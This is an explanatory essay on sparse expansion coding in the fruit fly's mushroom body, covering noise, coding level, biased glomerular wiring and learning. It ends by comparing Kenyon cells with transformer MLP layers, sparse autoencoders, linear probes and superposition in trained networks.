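| Coding level (f) | Noise after expansion |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 |

A small change in the input most affects cells near their thresholds, pushing some over and dropping others below. *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, a set of course slides by Mao and Ryali, explains that these cells make up a larger share of the active ones in a sparse code. At f = 0.01 the toy layer has only 20 active cells, and at this noise level about 12 or 13 of them, on average, drop out and others replace them when the same smell returns.

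A random layer pushes apart any two nearby inputs, whether they come from two similar flowers or from one flower on two occasions. It therefore increases differences that don't matter along with those that do. Marr's original argument for expansion considered patterns without noise, for which this separation only helps.

Babadi and Sompolinsky identified another drawback, which they call excess overlap. In the toy circuit, the typical size of the correlation between two unrelated smells is 1/√dim, or about 0.14 in the channels and 0.06 in the 2,000 cells. If the cells were independent, it would be 0.02. The average overlap is zero in all three cases, but some pairs of smells are much closer than others, and noise can make a reader confuse two smells that are close. Sompolinsky showed the cause with an expansion from 100 inputs to 1,000 cells. The activity varied in all 1,000 directions, but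 about 100 of them had extra variance left over from the input.

This is also why larger layers can't remove the errors. Without noise, Sompolinsky's model kept improving as the layer grew, but with noisy inputs its error levelled off above zero. The error also levelled off with several kinds of linear reader, including ones trained by correcting their errors. The cells all receive input from the same noisy channels, so adding cells doesn't average the noise away as adding independent receptors would.

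Stacking random layers increases the noise. In a series of layers like the toy one, each with a coding level of 0.1, noise of 0.2 grows to 0.49, then 0.74, then 0.89. Sompolinsky found that noise eventually reaches 1 from any starting level above zero, at which point the reader does no better than chance.

### How sparse the code should be

Sparser codes have a higher dimension but also more noise, so the best coding level depends on how noisy the input is. In the toy circuit with inhibition, lowering f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the dimension from 295 to about 1,250. This more than doubles the reader's SNR when channel noise is 0.2, but lowers it by about a quarter when the noise is 0.6.

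In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied randomly connected neurons that mix different sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context, and a reader that must tell combinations apart despite noise. Sparser activity improved discrimination but hurt generalisation. The best coding level (the fraction of neurons active) depended on the task, but it was close to 0.1 in all the realistic cases they analysed.

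That is close to the coding level of real Kenyon cells. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that evolution tuned the fly's code for this trade-off. Sompolinsky's error curves rise only gently as codes become denser than the optimum, so a fairly wide range of coding levels would work almost as well. Energy use or memory capacity could easily determine which of those levels the fly uses.

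Jortner's work on the locust, *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* (2013), models a circuit in which similar patterns in the projection neurons become even more similar in the Kenyon cells. This seems at first to contradict the finding about noise, but at least part of the disagreement comes from how difference is measured. Jortner measures the difference between two patterns as a share of all cells, while Babadi and Sompolinsky compare it with the difference between unrelated patterns. In the toy layer with f = 0.01, noise of 0.2 changes the state of only about 1.2% of all cells, but that is almost two thirds of the difference between two unrelated smells, which is about 2% of cells. The comparison with unrelated smells is more useful for a reader that must tell smells apart.

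### What changes when the input connections learn

Connections into the expanded layer can solve the noise problem if they reflect which inputs belong together. In Babadi and Sompolinsky's version, each cluster of input patterns gets its own sparse, random set of cells. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, then links the input neurons active at the cluster's centre to the cells in its set. A noisy input still resembles its own centre more than any other, so it mainly excites the right cells, and the threshold silences most of the others.

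A short calculation shows when this works. Suppose each cell has K inputs with values of +1 or −1, the connections store P clusters, and d is the input noise. The drive to cells in the correct set exceeds the drive to other cells by K(1 − d) on average. The stored connections for the other clusters add random drive with a standard deviation of about √(KPf(1 − f)). The gap between the right cells and the wrong ones, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

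(1 − d)√(K / (Pf(1 − f))).

With 100 inputs per cell, 100 clusters and noise of 0.2, the gap is 1.6 standard deviations at f = 0.5, 2.7 at f = 0.1 and 8 at f = 0.01. Sparse codes amplify noise when the connections are random but suppress it when the connections have learned the clusters, because each cell then takes part in fewer stored patterns. In Sompolinsky's model, a learned layer with f = 0.01 removed almost all the input noise and almost all the excess overlaps. Further learned layers reduced the noise towards zero unless it started very high.

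Mao and Ryali point out that this scheme requires knowing the centre of every cluster, which is in some ways more detailed information than labels, and that the overlaps become as bad as with random connections as the number of clusters grows. The formula explains why, since ten times as many clusters would reduce the gap at f = 0.01 from 8 to 2.5. Even with learned connections, the error levelled off above zero as the layer grew.

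Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also let the input connections learn, and found that this reversed the advantage of having few inputs. Training reduced the error on known patterns once cells had more than about ten inputs. This may be because the gap grows with √K in the formula. With 100 clusters, f = 0.1 and noise of 0.2, the gap is 0.7 standard deviations for cells with seven inputs and 1.9 for cells with 50. Cells with few inputs have too few connections for learning to help much. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may explain why neurons in the cerebral cortex, whose input connections can learn, have many inputs, while granule cells and Kenyon cells have few.

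Training also had a drawback. The dimension measured over arbitrary new patterns, instead of the known ones, fell below that of a random code. Babadi and Sompolinsky's scheme shows why. If every cell receives all 50 channels and the connections store only 20 clusters, each cell's connections are a weighted sum of the 20 cluster centres. Inputs can then vary in at least 30 directions without changing any cell's drive, and a later reader can't recover that variation. Random connections represent the known patterns less well but keep some sensitivity to every direction.

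*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (Asghari, Ram and Sinha, 2026) compares random input connections with connections trained together with the reader, at different expansion ratios, on 73 classification tasks and 48 regression tasks. The layers tested keep only their most strongly driven units, at most 10% of the total. The table gives the median gain in classification accuracy from training the connections.

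| Expansion ratio (M/N) | Gain from training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.30 |
| 256 | 0.13 |

The last gain was not statistically significant. At ratios around the fly's 40, training would add between 0.3 and 1 point, a small gain for a circuit that would also need a way to train these connections. A wide random layer gets most of the benefit because it contains enough combinations for some to be useful to the reader.

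This doesn't conflict with the drawback Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found, because Asghari and colleagues judged each trained layer on the task it was trained for. A layer can do well on that task while losing information another task needs.

They also tested sparse layers with trained connections. At expansion ratios of 2 and above, layers limited to 10% of units active scored within 0.7 points of equally wide layers that used a ReLU instead of a limit. With a limit of 1%, scores fell by 2.4 points at a ratio of 4 but by only 0.35 at a ratio of 256. Wider layers lose less from very sparse codes, presumably because they still have enough active units to describe each input. Reducing each active unit to a simple "on" lowered scores by less than 0.4 points at any width, so most of the useful information was in which units were active, not in how strongly they responded.

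### What a large enough expansion can represent

The results so far concern particular tasks and sizes. In *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020), Dasgupta and Tosh proved a much more general result about random expansions in which only the k most strongly driven of M cells stay on, so k/M corresponds to f. If M is large enough, a weighted sum of these on-or-off cells can approximate any continuous function of the input as closely as desired. A linear reader could therefore, in principle, learn any continuous relationship between smells and their value to the fly.

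In the proof, each input is a point on a sphere, and each cell is the point marking the input it responds to most strongly. The k active cells are the ones nearest the input. If each cell's weight is the desired function's value at that cell's point, divided by k, the reader's total is the function's average over the active cells' points. If these points are close to the input and the function is smooth, that average must be close to the function's value at the input.

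In many dimensions, even the nearest cells may be far from the input. On a sphere in three dimensions, the nearest 1% of random points lie within about 11 degrees of the input. In 50 dimensions, the nearest 10% extend to about 80 degrees, so the reader averages over points that barely resemble the input. To have even one cell on average within 11 degrees, the circuit would need more than 10³⁵ cells. Asghari and colleagues likewise describe these guarantees as holding only at impractical sizes, with M exponential in the number of inputs.

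Real inputs often vary in far fewer ways than the number of channels suggests, which might make the problem easier. Dasgupta and Tosh showed that keeping exactly the top k cells does not in general take advantage of this, although a variant that uses thresholds instead of competition between cells does. How a circuit makes its code sparse can therefore affect how many cells it needs, even at the same coding level.

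Sinha and Tosh (2026), in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, showed that a simple linear function of a sparse expansion code can also estimate how common inputs like the current one are. This could help an animal notice unfamiliar smells. The estimate's error shrinks with more data at the best rate that any method can guarantee, but that rate is very slow when inputs vary in many dimensions.

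These theorems support the fly's general design but don't explain how it works with only 2,000 cells. The fly only needs to attach good or bad values to a modest number of smells, not learn arbitrary functions, so the SNR formula is more useful for understanding its task.

### How the locust manages with dense wiring

The locust's circuit has the same basic plan but very different numbers. About 800 projection neurons connect to about 50,000 Kenyon cells, an expansion ratio of roughly 60. Each Kenyon cell receives input from about 400 projection neurons, or half of them. Each connection is very weak, at about 0.085 millivolts. Jortner estimates that a Kenyon cell needs around 100 simultaneous inputs to fire, while Turner and colleagues cite 70.

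Jortner argues that Kenyon cells differ most from one another when each connects to half the inputs. If each connection exists with probability c, two cells differ in their connection to a given projection neuron with probability 2c(1 − c). Across N projection neurons, they differ in 2Nc(1 − c) connections on average, which is highest at c = ½. For the locust, this gives an average of 400 differences across 800 projection neurons, and almost all pairs of cells differ in 350 to 450. In the fly, two cells with seven inputs each differ in only about 12 of 50 channels.

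By this measure the fly's wiring looks far from ideal, but differences in wiring only help if they lead to different responses. Two locust Kenyon cells also share about 200 inputs, so anything that excites many projection neurons raises the activity of all the Kenyon cells together. The toy circuit had the same problem. Connecting each cell to half the channels gave the highest dimension with inhibition, but a dimension of only 15 without it.

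If a smell makes 120 of the locust's projection neurons fire at once, a Kenyon cell connected to a random half of the projection neurons receives about 60 active inputs, with a standard deviation of 5.5. A threshold of 74 then lets 0.7% of the Kenyon cells fire. If a stronger smell makes 160 projection neurons fire, the average rises to 80 and the same threshold lets about 85% of the cells fire. With the fly's sparser wiring, the share of active cells is less sensitive to the strength of the smell. In the earlier toy circuit, where a cell needs six active inputs to fire, the same one-third increase, from 30 channels to 40, raised the share of active cells from 14% to 57%.

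Dense wiring therefore needs inhibition that tracks the strength of the input very closely. Jortner's model sets the threshold about 2.5 standard deviations above the average drive, which keeps roughly 1% of the cells active, and the threshold has to adapt as the drive changes. If the locust can do this, it gains cells that differ in hundreds of inputs, but it needs about 20 million connections, while the fly gets most of the available dimension with about 14,000.

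## Is the fly's wiring really random, and what do the departures do?

In the previous section's models, each Kenyon cell has a random set of input channels, and every channel is equally likely to be included. Real Kenyon cells come close to this, but some channels connect to many more cells than others do, and some channels, mostly ones that respond to food, connect to the same cells more often than expected by chance. The evidence for unequal odds is strong. The evidence for grouping is newer, and researchers disagree about how large the effect is and whether it helps the fly tell smells apart.

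### What "random" meant in the tracing study

Much of the evidence for random wiring comes from *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Caron, Ruta, Abbott and Axel, 2013). Caron and colleagues chose one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies, put dye into its claws and followed the dye back to the glomeruli that supplied them. *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that this tracing worked for about half of each cell's claws.

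Cheng, Charng and colleagues (2025) note in *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* that no two of the 200 cells had the same combination of glomeruli. On its own, this is weak evidence of random wiring. If each cell had four traced inputs, purely random wiring would produce a matching pair only about 8% of the time, but wiring with a fair amount of structure would rarely produce one either.

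A more sensitive test uses the whole table of connections, with a row for each cell and a column for each glomerulus. If certain glomeruli tended to supply the same cells, their columns would be correlated. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would find a direction with more variance than it finds in a shuffled table.

Whether the wiring looks random depends on how researchers shuffle the connections for comparison. Ellis, Bervoets and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body*, compared real and shuffled connection tables using four tables of 200 Kenyon cells each, from three species of fly. The real tables differed clearly from shuffled tables that gave all glomeruli equal odds of connecting, but not detectably from those that kept each glomerulus's actual share of the connections.

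"Random" is therefore a narrower claim than it sounds. Suppose channel i supplies a small share pᵢ of all connections. If the wiring is random in this sense, a cell with n inputs receives both channel i and channel j with a probability of about

n(n − 1)pᵢpⱼ.

Knowing one of a cell's inputs doesn't help to predict the others, but the shares themselves can be very unequal.

Some of the fly's glomeruli supply many more connections to the mushroom body than others. With 51 glomeruli, an equal share would be about 2%. Hayashi, MacKenzie and colleagues (2022) found in *Mushroom body input connections form independently of sensory activity in Drosophila melanogaster* that DP1m, a glomerulus that responds to acids from fermenting fruit, supplied 5.1% of the connections they traced in normal flies, while another, VL1, supplied 0.6%. Glomeruli for the smells of parasitic wasps and toxic microbes are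 also among those with the fewest connections. These smells trigger strong innate avoidance, probably through pathways outside the mushroom body, so the fly may have little need to learn about them.

### What a larger wiring map added

Zheng and colleagues traced connections in electron-microscope images of a whole fly brain and identified the inputs to 7,102 claws on 1,356 Kenyon cells, about 62% of all the claws on one side of the brain. For every pair of channels, they then tested whether a cell with input from one was more likely than expected to have input from the other.

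A group of mostly food-responsive channels supplied 1,916 claws in the real brain, 35% more than expected by chance. In 10,000 simulated networks that connected each claw to a projection neuron's swelling at random, the same channels supplied 1,422 claws on average. The excess was concentrated in two of the three main types of Kenyon cell, αβ and α′β′, while the third type, γ, showed little or no structure.

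Part of the excess arises because about 16 claws wrap around each swelling of a food-responsive neuron, compared with 11 for other neurons. When the team built this difference into the simulation, the group became weaker but remained. It disappeared only when they also accounted for location, by connecting each claw to one of its five nearest swellings. This version predicted 1,891 claws, close to the real number. Claws seem to connect to more or less whatever is nearby, but food-responsive projection neurons end close together, in regions where αβ and α′β′ cells also branch. The wiring can therefore be nearly random at close range and still have structure across the mushroom body.

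Earlier studies could easily have missed this. Suppose ten channels each supply 2% of the connections, and pairs of them occur on the same cell 30% more often than expected by chance. With 250 cells and about 3.5 traced inputs per cell, the network would have about 51 such pairings, compared with about 39 by chance, a difference of less than two standard deviations. With the 1,356 cells and 5.2 inputs per cell that Zheng and colleagues had, the counts would be about 690 and 530, a difference of almost seven standard deviations. When they cut their data down to the size of the 2013 study, the food group disappeared.

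Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a wiring map of another fly. To detect a cell type's preferences, they needed at least 80 cells for the αβ type and at least 100 for each of the other two types. When they removed half of the γ cells' connections, they could no longer detect a preference, even with every γ cell included.

Zheng and colleagues also found a similar food group in that second fly. But *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, which analysed the same map earlier, described the departures from randomness as relatively modest. Zheng and colleagues think this is partly because its comparison networks already included the unequal shares. That seems right, and it means much of the disagreement is about which departures to count. The unequal shares are large, while the extra tendency of food channels to connect to the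 same cells is present in both brains but smaller, and location explains most of it.

### Where the unequal shares come from

A channel might gain connections because it is often active. Hayashi and colleagues tested this with mutant flies that lack Orco, a protein that most smell receptors need to work. At least 37 of the 51 glomeruli receive their input from receptors that need Orco, so these flies can smell very little. The team traced a total of 1,786 connections to 250 Kenyon cells in mutant flies and 250 in normal flies.

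No glomerulus's share differed significantly between normal and mutant flies. Across all the shares, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two groups, which would be zero if their distributions were identical, was 0.115. Shuffled tables that kept the observed shares were 0.087 to 0.149 away from the real ones, and tables with equal odds were 0.227 to 0.266 away. The fly therefore seems to develop its unequal shares without normal experience of smells. Hayashi and colleagues didn't detect the food group in either kind of fly, but they accept that their method may be unable to detect it, and that finding out whether the group depends on experience may require a full wiring map of a mutant.

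If genes set these shares, evolution can change them. Ellis and colleagues compared the usual laboratory fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, with *D. simulans*, which lives in similar places, and *D. sechellia*, which specialises in noni, a toxic fruit. One acid-sensing glomerulus that responds to noni supplied 3.2% of the connections in *D. sechellia*, 1.0% in *D. melanogaster* and 0.7% in *D. simulans*. A glomerulus for farnesol, a smell of citrus fruit and yeast, supplied 1.4% in *D. sechellia*, 4.5% in *D. melanogaster* and 4.9% in *D. simulans*.

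*D. simulans* is more closely related to *D. sechellia* than to *D. melanogaster*, yet its shares are more like those of *D. melanogaster*. Diet therefore explains the pattern better than ancestry does, though with only one specialist species the comparison can't rule out other causes. The anatomical changes in *D. sechellia* differ by channel. The noni-sensing projection neurons form more swellings, while the farnesol glomerulus has fewer projection neurons.

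### How the breadth of a response affects learning

Unequal shares should change how many Kenyon cells a smell activates. The table shows this for a toy circuit in which each of 2,000 Kenyon cells has seven inputs and fires when at least three are active. Every smell activates ten channels, but these channels supply different shares of the connections. As in the earlier example of learning, each active cell adds 1 unit of input to an approach neuron, and a shock halves the strength of that connection.

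| Share of all connections from the smell's ten channels | Kenyon cells that fire | Drop in the approach neuron's input after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 26 units |
| 20% | 15% | 148 units |
| 30% | 35% | 353 units |

Tripling the share multiplies the number of active cells by almost 14, because a cell needs several active inputs at once. If the output neuron has a fixed amount of background noise, the fly should learn the smell in the last row much more easily. Inhibition from APL would narrow the range in a real fly.

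*Connectivity biases generate a learning hierarchy in the Drosophila mushroom body*, a 2025 preprint, measured this relationship in flies. It reappeared in August 2026 as *Biased projection neuron-Kenyon cell connectivity shapes odor representations and learning*. Some types of projection neuron connect to Kenyon cells up to 15 times more often than others, and the Kenyon cells' responses grew with the number of these connections. Flies formed strong memories of smells that activated more than 20% of the Kenyon cells, but learned poorly when a smell activated fewer than 10%.

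Those percentages are higher than the 6% that Turner and colleagues found for an average smell, but the figures are hard to compare directly because they depend on what counts as a response. The ranking of the smells is probably more reliable than the exact cutoffs.

VL1 is an exception. Its projection neurons have few connections to Kenyon cells, yet activating them produced broad Kenyon cell activity. Flies still failed to learn. The interpretation in the preprint is that a gate in the circuit can block learning. Whatever the mechanism, a broad response is evidently not enough for learning, and the number of direct connections doesn't always predict how broad a response will be.

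Ellis and colleagues found a related pattern with different smells. They trained flies to associate a smell with shocks, then gave them a choice between the smell and its solvent, mineral oil. *D. melanogaster* learned best when the channels that respond to a smell supplied a large combined share of the connections. But no species learned farnesol well, even though its main glomerulus has one of the larger shares in *D. melanogaster*. The toy circuit suggests that this is because a single channel with 4.5% of the connections would provide three or more inputs to only about 0.3% of the cells, too few for a useful memory. By that reasoning, the broad activity from VL1 is even more surprising.

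This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of connectivity. The correlation rests on four smells, and the ones with more connections also tended to activate more channels. *D. sechellia* learned hexanoic acid, part of the smell of noni, worse than the other two species, despite the extra connections from its main noni-sensing channel. It learns poorly in general, possibly because it makes less dopamine, so this result is hard to interpret.

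A choice between a smell and mineral oil is also a weak test of how well flies tell similar smells apart. The APL experiments suggest that a broad response can make similar smells harder to tell apart, even if it makes the smell itself easier to learn.

### Whether structured wiring helps discrimination

Zheng and colleagues tested this in a model by comparing the real wiring with several random versions, using a reader to classify patterns of activity. When signals came from all 51 types of projection neuron, the network in which every type was equally likely to connect made the fewest errors, and errors increased as the wiring became more realistic. When only food-responsive types and others in the same overrepresented group were active, the realistic networks regained accuracy.

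Zheng and colleagues compare the arrangement to the fovea, the small part of the retina that sees in most detail. The fly samples combinations of food channels more densely than other combinations, so it has more cells for telling food smells apart. This result comes from one simple model with no feedback, though, and they say the effect on a living fly's memory is unknown.

Two later projects studied each type of Kenyon cell separately. Cheng and colleagues found that food-related channels connect to all three types, while another group, which includes some pheromone channels, connects mainly to γ cells. In their simulations, αβ cells were the most sensitive to food-like patterns. When patterns drew on channels from every group, γ cell responses had the highest dimension, which should help a reader distinguish a wide variety of smells.

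The team checked part of this in living flies. They used the wiring map and a database of receptor responses to predict how strongly each region of the mushroom body would respond to eight smells, then imaged those regions in ten flies. The predicted differences between regions explained 57% of the variance in the measured ones, and shuffled wiring did not reproduce the measured differences. This is good evidence that the structure affects activity, but the team didn't test whether flies use that structure to tell smells apart.

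The other project first appeared as a preprint in January 2025, *Odour representations supporting ethology-relevant categorisation and discrimination in the Drosophila mushroom body*, and was later published in a journal as *Biased connectivity shapes food odor categorization in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Chan, Kalle Kossio and Tavosanis, 2026). The team recorded how each cell type responded to smells related to food and to other needs. In αβ cells, and partly in α′β′ cells, the response patterns for food smells were separate from those for other smells. The γ cells showed no such separation. Simulations suggested that the unequal inputs to αβ cells account for most of the separation.

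Both projects conclude that αβ cells favour food and that γ cells sample more generally. Cheng and colleagues emphasise the γ cells' role in discrimination, whereas Chan and colleagues found in their preprint that αβ and α′β′ cells also respond to different food smells with distinct patterns, which would support fine discrimination among foods.

These claims are compatible if they concern different comparisons. A cell type with many combinations of food channels but few combinations of other channels would separate one fruit from another well, yet have a low dimension across all possible smells. The model by Zheng and colleagues behaves much like this. Food smells can also form a group and remain distinguishable, as long as the differences within the group are larger than the noise.

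There is still some doubt about what the food group represents. One of two public reviewers of the preprint by Chan and colleagues pointed out that most of the food smells were esters, a class of chemicals common in fruit, while the other smells were more varied. The αβ cells might therefore be separating esters from other chemicals. Cheng and colleagues found that the food-related glomeruli are especially sensitive to short-chain esters, which gives this worry some support. However, *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* (2023) reports that the mushroom body reorganises smells around their relationships in natural sources, whereas responses in the receptors partly reflect chemistry. The reviewer suggested testing food smells that aren't esters, such as ethanol and acetic acid, which would help settle this.

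The same review raised two other problems. Chan and colleagues had adjusted some of their model's settings to fit the recordings, and this adjustment may have produced part of the separation. They also did not test behaviour. If αβ cells help flies group or distinguish food smells, silencing those cells should impair this ability more than silencing γ cells would.

### Why output neurons can agree when Kenyon cells don't

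Because each fly has its own combinations of inputs, the same smell activates different Kenyon cells in different flies. Zheng and colleagues describe recordings from 23 Kenyon cells, of which only two had identical response profiles across flies. Even so, the output neurons' responses to a smell are often similar across flies.

*Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) traced this similarity, which does not require learning, to the large number of Kenyon cells that converge on each output neuron.

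In the toy circuit, suppose an output neuron sums the activity of all 2,000 Kenyon cells with equal weights, and flies differ only in the random combinations of inputs those cells receive. A smell that activates 15% of the cells gives the output neuron about 296 units, with a standard deviation of 16 across flies. One that activates 35% gives it about 706, with a standard deviation of 21. Almost every fly will respond more strongly to the second smell, even though no particular Kenyon cell behaves the same way in all of them. If the output neuron summed only 20 cells, the totals would be about 3 ± 1.6 and 7 ± 2.1, and some flies would respond more strongly to the first smell.

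This common response carries limited information about the smell. Two smells that activate different patterns of Kenyon cells, but equally many of them, give an untrained output neuron the same total. The neuron can respond differently to them only if its weights differ between cells, and learning has to set those weights separately in each fly. Output neurons do differ somewhat between flies, and Cheng and colleagues cite work in which this variation was smaller in mutants with impaired learning. The common response seems to arise because many Kenyon cells converge on each output neuron, and experience then seems to make the output neurons differ more between flies.

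Convergence also can't explain every similarity between flies. Cheng and colleagues point out that if all types of Kenyon cell sampled the channels in the same way, one type would not consistently prefer particular chemicals. They measured differences between types, so the wiring must have at least some consistent preference.

### Whether flies can learn arbitrary patterns

If Kenyon cells form a general-purpose code, a fly should be able to learn patterns that no natural smell produces. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* (2020) by activating arbitrary sets of projection neurons with heat-sensitive genes. They found that flies could learn the resulting patterns as cues, just as they learn smells.

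This is more direct evidence for a flexible code than the wiring maps provide. Flies can't have evolved a particular response to a set of neurons that the experimenters picked, so they must have attached a value to whichever Kenyon cells the pattern activated. But flies don't learn all patterns equally well, since they failed to learn from VL1 activity. Telling two similar arbitrary patterns apart is also harder than learning that a single pattern predicts a shock.

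### What the fly gives up for priority

Kenyon cells would make the fullest use of the 50 channels if they were equally likely to connect to each one. A simple measure of how many channels they effectively sample is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is channel i's share of the connections. This is 50 when all shares are equal and falls to 40 if ten favoured channels supply 4% each and the other forty supply 1.5% each. The fly can therefore give some channels almost three times the weight of others and lose only about a fifth of its effective channels.

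Responses overlap more for smells that use the favoured channels. In the toy circuit, when two smells share no active channels and each smell's ten channels supply 20% of the connections, only about 4% of the cells that fire for one also fire for the other. When each set supplies 30%, the overlap rises to 16%, simply because both responses are broader. The fly can learn such smells easily, but what it learns about one carries over more to the other. At 10%, the overlap is below 1%, but each smell activates so few cells that the fly may barely learn it.

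Having several types of Kenyon cell may reduce this trade-off. If αβ cells favour food channels while γ cells sample channels more evenly, output neurons can draw on both, and the fly keeps a general code for smells that don't yet matter to it. Cheng and colleagues favour this explanation, and their simulations support it. But as with the idea of a fovea for food, nobody has shown that a fly with more even wiring would do worse in its natural surroundings.

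The unequal shares also commit the fly to priorities that suited its ancestors. A fly that grows up with almost no sense of smell develops the same shares as any other, so a change of diet within its lifetime probably won't shift them much. Learning can still change the weights of the output neurons, but an important new smell that arrives through channels with few connections activates fewer cells that learning can use.

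## Does the comparison with trained networks hold?

The fly's expansion forms before the fly has smelled anything, and learning then mainly changes the connections to the output neurons. In a language model, training sets almost every connection. How well the fly's results carry over depends on which part of the model someone is trying to read.

### How the parts line up

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of d numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. They expand the d numbers into a wider set of units, apply a ReLU or a similar threshold-like function to each unit, and then combine the units into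 d numbers again.

The table uses the sizes of the smallest GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The MLP activity figures come from a three-layer model of the same design that Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues trained as a baseline in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023).

| | Kenyon cells | Residual stream | MLP layer | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
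| Width | 2,000 cells, 40 times the input | 768 numbers | 3,072 units, 4 times the stream | Set by the researcher, usually several times the layer it describes or more |
| Share active for one input | 5% to 10% | Practically all | 17% to 30% | A small share |
| What learning sets | Mainly the output connections | Everything that writes to it or reads from it | Input and output connections | Input and output connections, after the model is finished |
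| What reads it | 34 output neurons | All later layers | A weighted sum back into the stream | A weighted sum that rebuilds the activations, and researchers |

In a trained network, the MLP layer is the closest match to the Kenyon cells, because it also has an expansion, a threshold and a readout that only sums its inputs. Two results suggest that the details of the fly's circuit aren't essential. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a model built from the wiring map of a fly larva, separated smells using only the Kenyon cells' threshold, with its APL neurons switched off. Any similar sparse expansion with a threshold would have done the same. *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression* (2026) reduces the mushroom body to an expansion, a threshold and a linear classifier, and reaches the same conclusions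 with a plain ReLU as with only 5% to 10% of cells active.

An MLP layer expands its input only fourfold, well below the ratios of 10 to 50 where the benefit of random expansion levels off. Each unit also reads the whole residual stream, instead of about seven channels as a Kenyon cell does. With random weights and no inhibition, units wired this densely would fire together, so any advantage of an MLP layer must come from its learned weights.

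The residual stream does the opposite of the fly's expansion, packing many features into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Klindt and colleagues argue that brains and artificial networks probably both do this, because the world has more properties than either has neurons. The stream also has no threshold of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the individual numbers in a layer without one have no special status. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read it gives exactly the same model. A rotation can turn one active number into hundreds, so the coding level of a residual stream means very little.

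A sparse autoencoder attached to the stream resembles the fly's circuit more closely, but its purpose is different. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one feature they can name, whereas a Kenyon cell responds to an arbitrary combination of channels, and nothing in the fly needs to interpret that cell alone. The fly also acts on its expanded code, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the model without taking part in its computation.

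The best match is between an output neuron and a linear probe. *A descriptive analysis of olfactory sensation and memory in Drosophila* (Rohlfs, 2022) describes the fly's representation of smells as largely fixed, with learning attaching good or bad associations to it. Fitting a probe to a finished model is similar, since it adjusts the probe and leaves the model's representation unchanged.

Noise means different things in the two systems. A fly's receptors respond a little differently each time it meets the same flower, while a language model computes essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text. For a probe that detects French, the equivalent of noise is everything else that varies between French texts, such as topic and tone. This variation can be systematic. If all the French texts used to fit the probe are about cooking, a French legal contract may differ from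 them in a consistent direction, and averaging over more cooking texts won't remove that difference.

### Who has compared the fly with artificial networks

In *Insect Cyborgs*, Delahunt and Kutz (2018) used a model of a moth's olfactory system with 85 inputs, 2,500 sparsely active units and ten outputs. They trained the model to recognise handwritten characters, then gave its ten output values to standard classifiers as extra inputs. This cut the classifiers' errors by 20% to 60% on average. The useful information was already in the pixels, but the classifiers had failed to use it.

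That is close to the question of readability, but the moth model learned from labelled examples, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to its random expansion. Delahunt and Kutz also found that its outputs usually helped the classifiers far more than extra inputs from standard methods such as principal component analysis. They wanted to improve classifiers trained on few examples, not to read what another network had represented.

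The nearest link to interpretability is a doctoral thesis by Bricken (2025), *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*. It covers both brain-like memory circuits and sparse autoencoders for language models, but it compares the brain circuits to attention rather than to MLP layers. The comparison uses sparse distributed memory, a 1988 theory in which each pattern is stored in the neurons whose addresses are close to it and retrieved by reading from the neurons close to a query. The theory fits the anatomy of the cerebellum, and Bricken notes that the fly's mushroom body has a similar structure. He showed that this memory's weighting of stored patterns closely approximates attention, under conditions that he confirmed in trained GPT-2 models. So the same kind of circuit can have wiring that resembles an MLP layer but perform a computation that resembles attention.

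*Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) compares the fly's expansion to the routing step in a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input to a few of its many specialised parts. The goal is to learn new tasks without overwriting old ones. No published work appears to use the fly to predict how easily people can read features in a trained network.

### Why training makes features share dimensions

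Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With features x, weights W and offsets b, the network computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The second step is a little like the fly's expansion because it spreads d numbers over F thresholded units, most of which should be inactive. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

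Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features. Each is active with probability p, independently, at a strength between 0 and 1. The network could store one feature perfectly and always output the average value for the other, which gives a mean error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store both in opposite directions, as in the earlier example with h = x₁ − x₂, where a ReLU errs only when both are active. The mean error is then p²/3. When each feature is active on 1% of inputs, storing both reduces the error about 100-fold. It remains the better option until p exceeds 57%.

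Importance changes this threshold. If errors on the second feature count a tenth as much, sharing is better only when p is below 16%. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, networks trained on dense features kept the most important ones, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, the less important ones were the first to share dimensions. Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

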